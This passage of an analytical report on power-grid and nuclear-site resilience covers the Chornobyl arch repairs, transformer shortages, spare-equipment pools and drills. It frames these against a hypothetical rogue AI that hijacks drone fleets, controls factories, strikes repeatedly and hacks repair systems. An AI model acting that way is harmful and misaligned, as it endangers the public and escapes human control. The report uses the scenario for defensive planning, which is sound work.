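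A fuller IAEA assessment in late 2025 concluded that the arch had lost its primary safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, but that its load-bearing structure had no permanent damage. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which manages the repair fund, warns in *Making Chornobyl safe* that the steel will corrode unless engineers fully restore the arch by 2030.

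The estimated repair cost has risen from over €100 million to at least €500 million. Donors pledged €303 million at a conference in Paris on 9 November 2026, according to the EBRD (2026). The main repairs are due to run from 2028 to 2030 (Interfax-Ukraine, *EBRD aims to raise EUR 500 mln by end-2027*, 2026). If the drone cost $50,000, the upper price given earlier for a Shahed, the repair will cost more than 10,000 times as much.

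The strike is weak evidence about working reactors, because light cladding over an arch is very different from the thick concrete of a reactor building. But it shows that a nuclear site can avoid a release of radiation and still suffer damage that takes five years to repair. Nuclear operators should therefore also check buildings other than the reactor building, especially those that hold waste or supply power.

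### How prepared Europe's utilities are

In February 2026, Eurelectric, the trade association of Europe's electricity industry, published *Battle-tested power systems*, a study of Ukraine's experience (Steinwand and Cossa, 2026). Eurelectric also asked European utilities to rate, from 1 to 10, their readiness for sabotage, cyberattacks and other crises.

Power Magazine's *Europe’s Grid Is Already a Hybrid War Target* reports that the utilities' average self-rating was 6.7. Eurelectric itself says this is too high, because the utilities that took part were the ones that already cared about preparedness. Self-ratings are also poor evidence of how fast a company could restore power.

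Many EU countries missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting into national law a directive on protecting critical services. Contact between utilities and national authorities is mostly informal, and information tends to flow only one way. Nordic and Baltic companies are better prepared, and Finland includes its grid operator in national defence planning, with joint exercises and compulsory stockpiles.

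Eurelectric says the state should handle military defence, while utilities should prepare for attacks, respond to them and recover from them. It recommends barriers at the most important substations, stocks of spare equipment, regular exercises and stronger cybersecurity. It also wants part of the roughly €250 billion it expects governments to spend on infrastructure protection and cybersecurity under NATO's new targets. Its members would benefit from that money, but the IEA, which does not represent utilities, recommends much the same measures.

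### Spare transformers and mobile substations

A utility that loses a large transformer can install a spare, borrow one or order a new one. US delivery times for new transformers have risen since 2022 from about six months to more than two years, according to a Johns Hopkins University study described in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026). A survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found average waits of 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 weeks for the largest, which connect power stations to the grid (Global Data Center Hub, *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, 2026). Some orders take more than three years, according to *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (Seattle DJC).

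The shortage will probably last. The Johns Hopkins researchers expect the United States to be nearly 15% short of transformers by 2030 if demand grows quickly, and they attribute up to two-thirds of expected equipment shortages to data centres. US factories met only 20% of domestic demand for large transformers in 2025 (RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*).

Suppose an attack destroys five large transformers and the utility has two spares, which it can install in four weeks. At the average delivery time, replacing the other three would take about two and a half years. With five spares, the utility could replace all of them in four weeks. A few extra spares could therefore help more than a modest improvement in interception.

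US power companies already share spare transformers through the industry's Spare Transformer Equipment Program and Grid Assurance. These programs mainly serve large utilities and leave out most cooperatives and publicly owned companies, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America’s Power Grid*. Sharing also helps less if AI-directed drones attack several members at once, because they would all need the same spares.

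Europe has fewer published figures on delivery times, but its utilities buy in the same strained world market. Finland's grid operator keeps emergency parts in warehouses around the country. The manufacturer Hitachi Energy has sold hundreds of mobile substations, which crews can bring to a damaged site and use while they wait for permanent equipment. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania plan to sign an agreement in January 2027 for a joint reserve of equipment such as transformers, transmission towers and generators (Teige, *Baltic Grids Plan Shared Emergency Equipment*, 2026).

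Larger reserves are still proposals. Ukrenergo's chief executive called in September for a Europe-wide stock of high-voltage equipment, and on 2 December the European Commission presented an overhaul of energy security rules that covers sabotage and cyberattacks (NewsIreland.EU's *EU energy security overhaul amid ‘dangerous times’*, 2026). TEPSA's *Europe’s energy security in 2026* (2026) finds that current EU rules give too little assurance that spare equipment and skilled workers would be available if several disruptions happened at once.

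### Crowds, repeated attacks and attacks on repair

Organisers cannot put a concrete shelter around 70,000 spectators at an open-air match. They can save some lives if a drone hits by keeping exits clear, avoiding long queues at the gates and having ambulances ready. But most of a crowd's protection has to come from stopping drones before they hit, so stadiums need strong defences even if other infrastructure can be built to absorb damage.

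A rogue AI might also attack repeatedly. Russia has often hit the same energy site twice in quick succession, which the IEA considers proof that physical protection alone is not enough. A second strike can destroy what crews have just repaired, and it endangers the crews.

The AI could combine drones with hacking. Disrupting the computers that control the grid, track spare parts or send out repair crews could make a small amount of physical damage last much longer. Ukraine's largest private energy company, DTEK, told Eurelectric that cyberattacks had continued throughout the war and increased by 30–40%. In December 2025 hackers broke into systems at Polish heat and power plants, though defenders prevented a blackout.

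Defenders can also learn from each wave by studying the wreckage, tracing the aircraft and finding out how the attacker obtained them. If the AI had hijacked a delivery fleet, the owner could ground it and fix the fault, as DJI fixed one in its vacuum cleaners. RUSI's *Fighting for the Light* argues that air defence in Ukraine forces Russia to plan more complex attacks, so it can strike fewer targets less often. On this view, even an imperfect defence allows more time for repairs.

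Shelters and spares also give defenders more time to find the source of the drones. If a country has 12 spare transformers and each wave of attacks destroys four, the spares last for three waves, or six if shelters halve the losses. With a month between waves, the shelters would give defenders three more months.

This reply is convincing for an AI that depends on hijacked aircraft or a few human helpers, because it could lose them after the first attack. It is weaker for an AI that controls factories. Russia has kept attacking for years despite exposing its methods, and it has changed its tactics as Ukraine adapted. The reply also fails if the first wave hits so many sites at once that defenders have no time to learn from it. The best protection in that case would be large, scattered stocks of spares and staff who can run the grid by hand.

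The IEA recommends keeping skilled technicians on the payroll instead of outsourcing maintenance, and having radios that work when normal networks fail. Both would help against a cyberattack aimed at disrupting repairs, and would reduce the danger, raised in RAND's port scenario, that people might no longer know how to do the work without robots.

### Measuring how much resilience is worth

The IEA admits that the benefits of resilience are much harder to measure than its costs. It points to a method that multiplies the losses an investment would prevent in an extreme event by the probability of the event. If $30 million of spares would prevent $2 billion of losses, they are worth buying once the chance of needing them over their lifetime exceeds 1.5%.

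Nobody can give a reliable probability for an AI-directed attack, but planners don't need one if other dangers already justify the cost of a protective measure. Spare equipment also helps after storms, sabotage and ordinary breakdowns. Concrete shelters have fewer other uses, so the case for them in a peaceful country depends more on the risk of attack.

Ukraine could supply the most important missing figure by publishing how many times sheltered and unsheltered transformers were hit and how many of each were destroyed. It could give totals without naming any site. If shelters cut the share destroyed from 60% to 20%, about 25 hits on each group would probably be enough to show the difference. Analysts would need to compare hits from similar weapons, because Russia may use missiles against sheltered transformers and drones against the rest.

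Utilities could use unannounced drills to measure how quickly they can recover. An independent team would declare several transformers lost, switch off the usual communications and planning software, and time how long staff took to find spares, arrange transport and restore supply by another route. The team would declare a second loss two weeks later, before the utility had restocked its spares.

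The results would show how good interception has to be. If shelters withstand 80% of hits, a sheltered power station that stops half the drones will suffer as much damage as an unsheltered one that stops 90%. If shelters withstand only 20%, the same station will suffer as much damage as an unsheltered one that stops 60%, and its operator would have a much stronger reason to pay for crews and interceptors.
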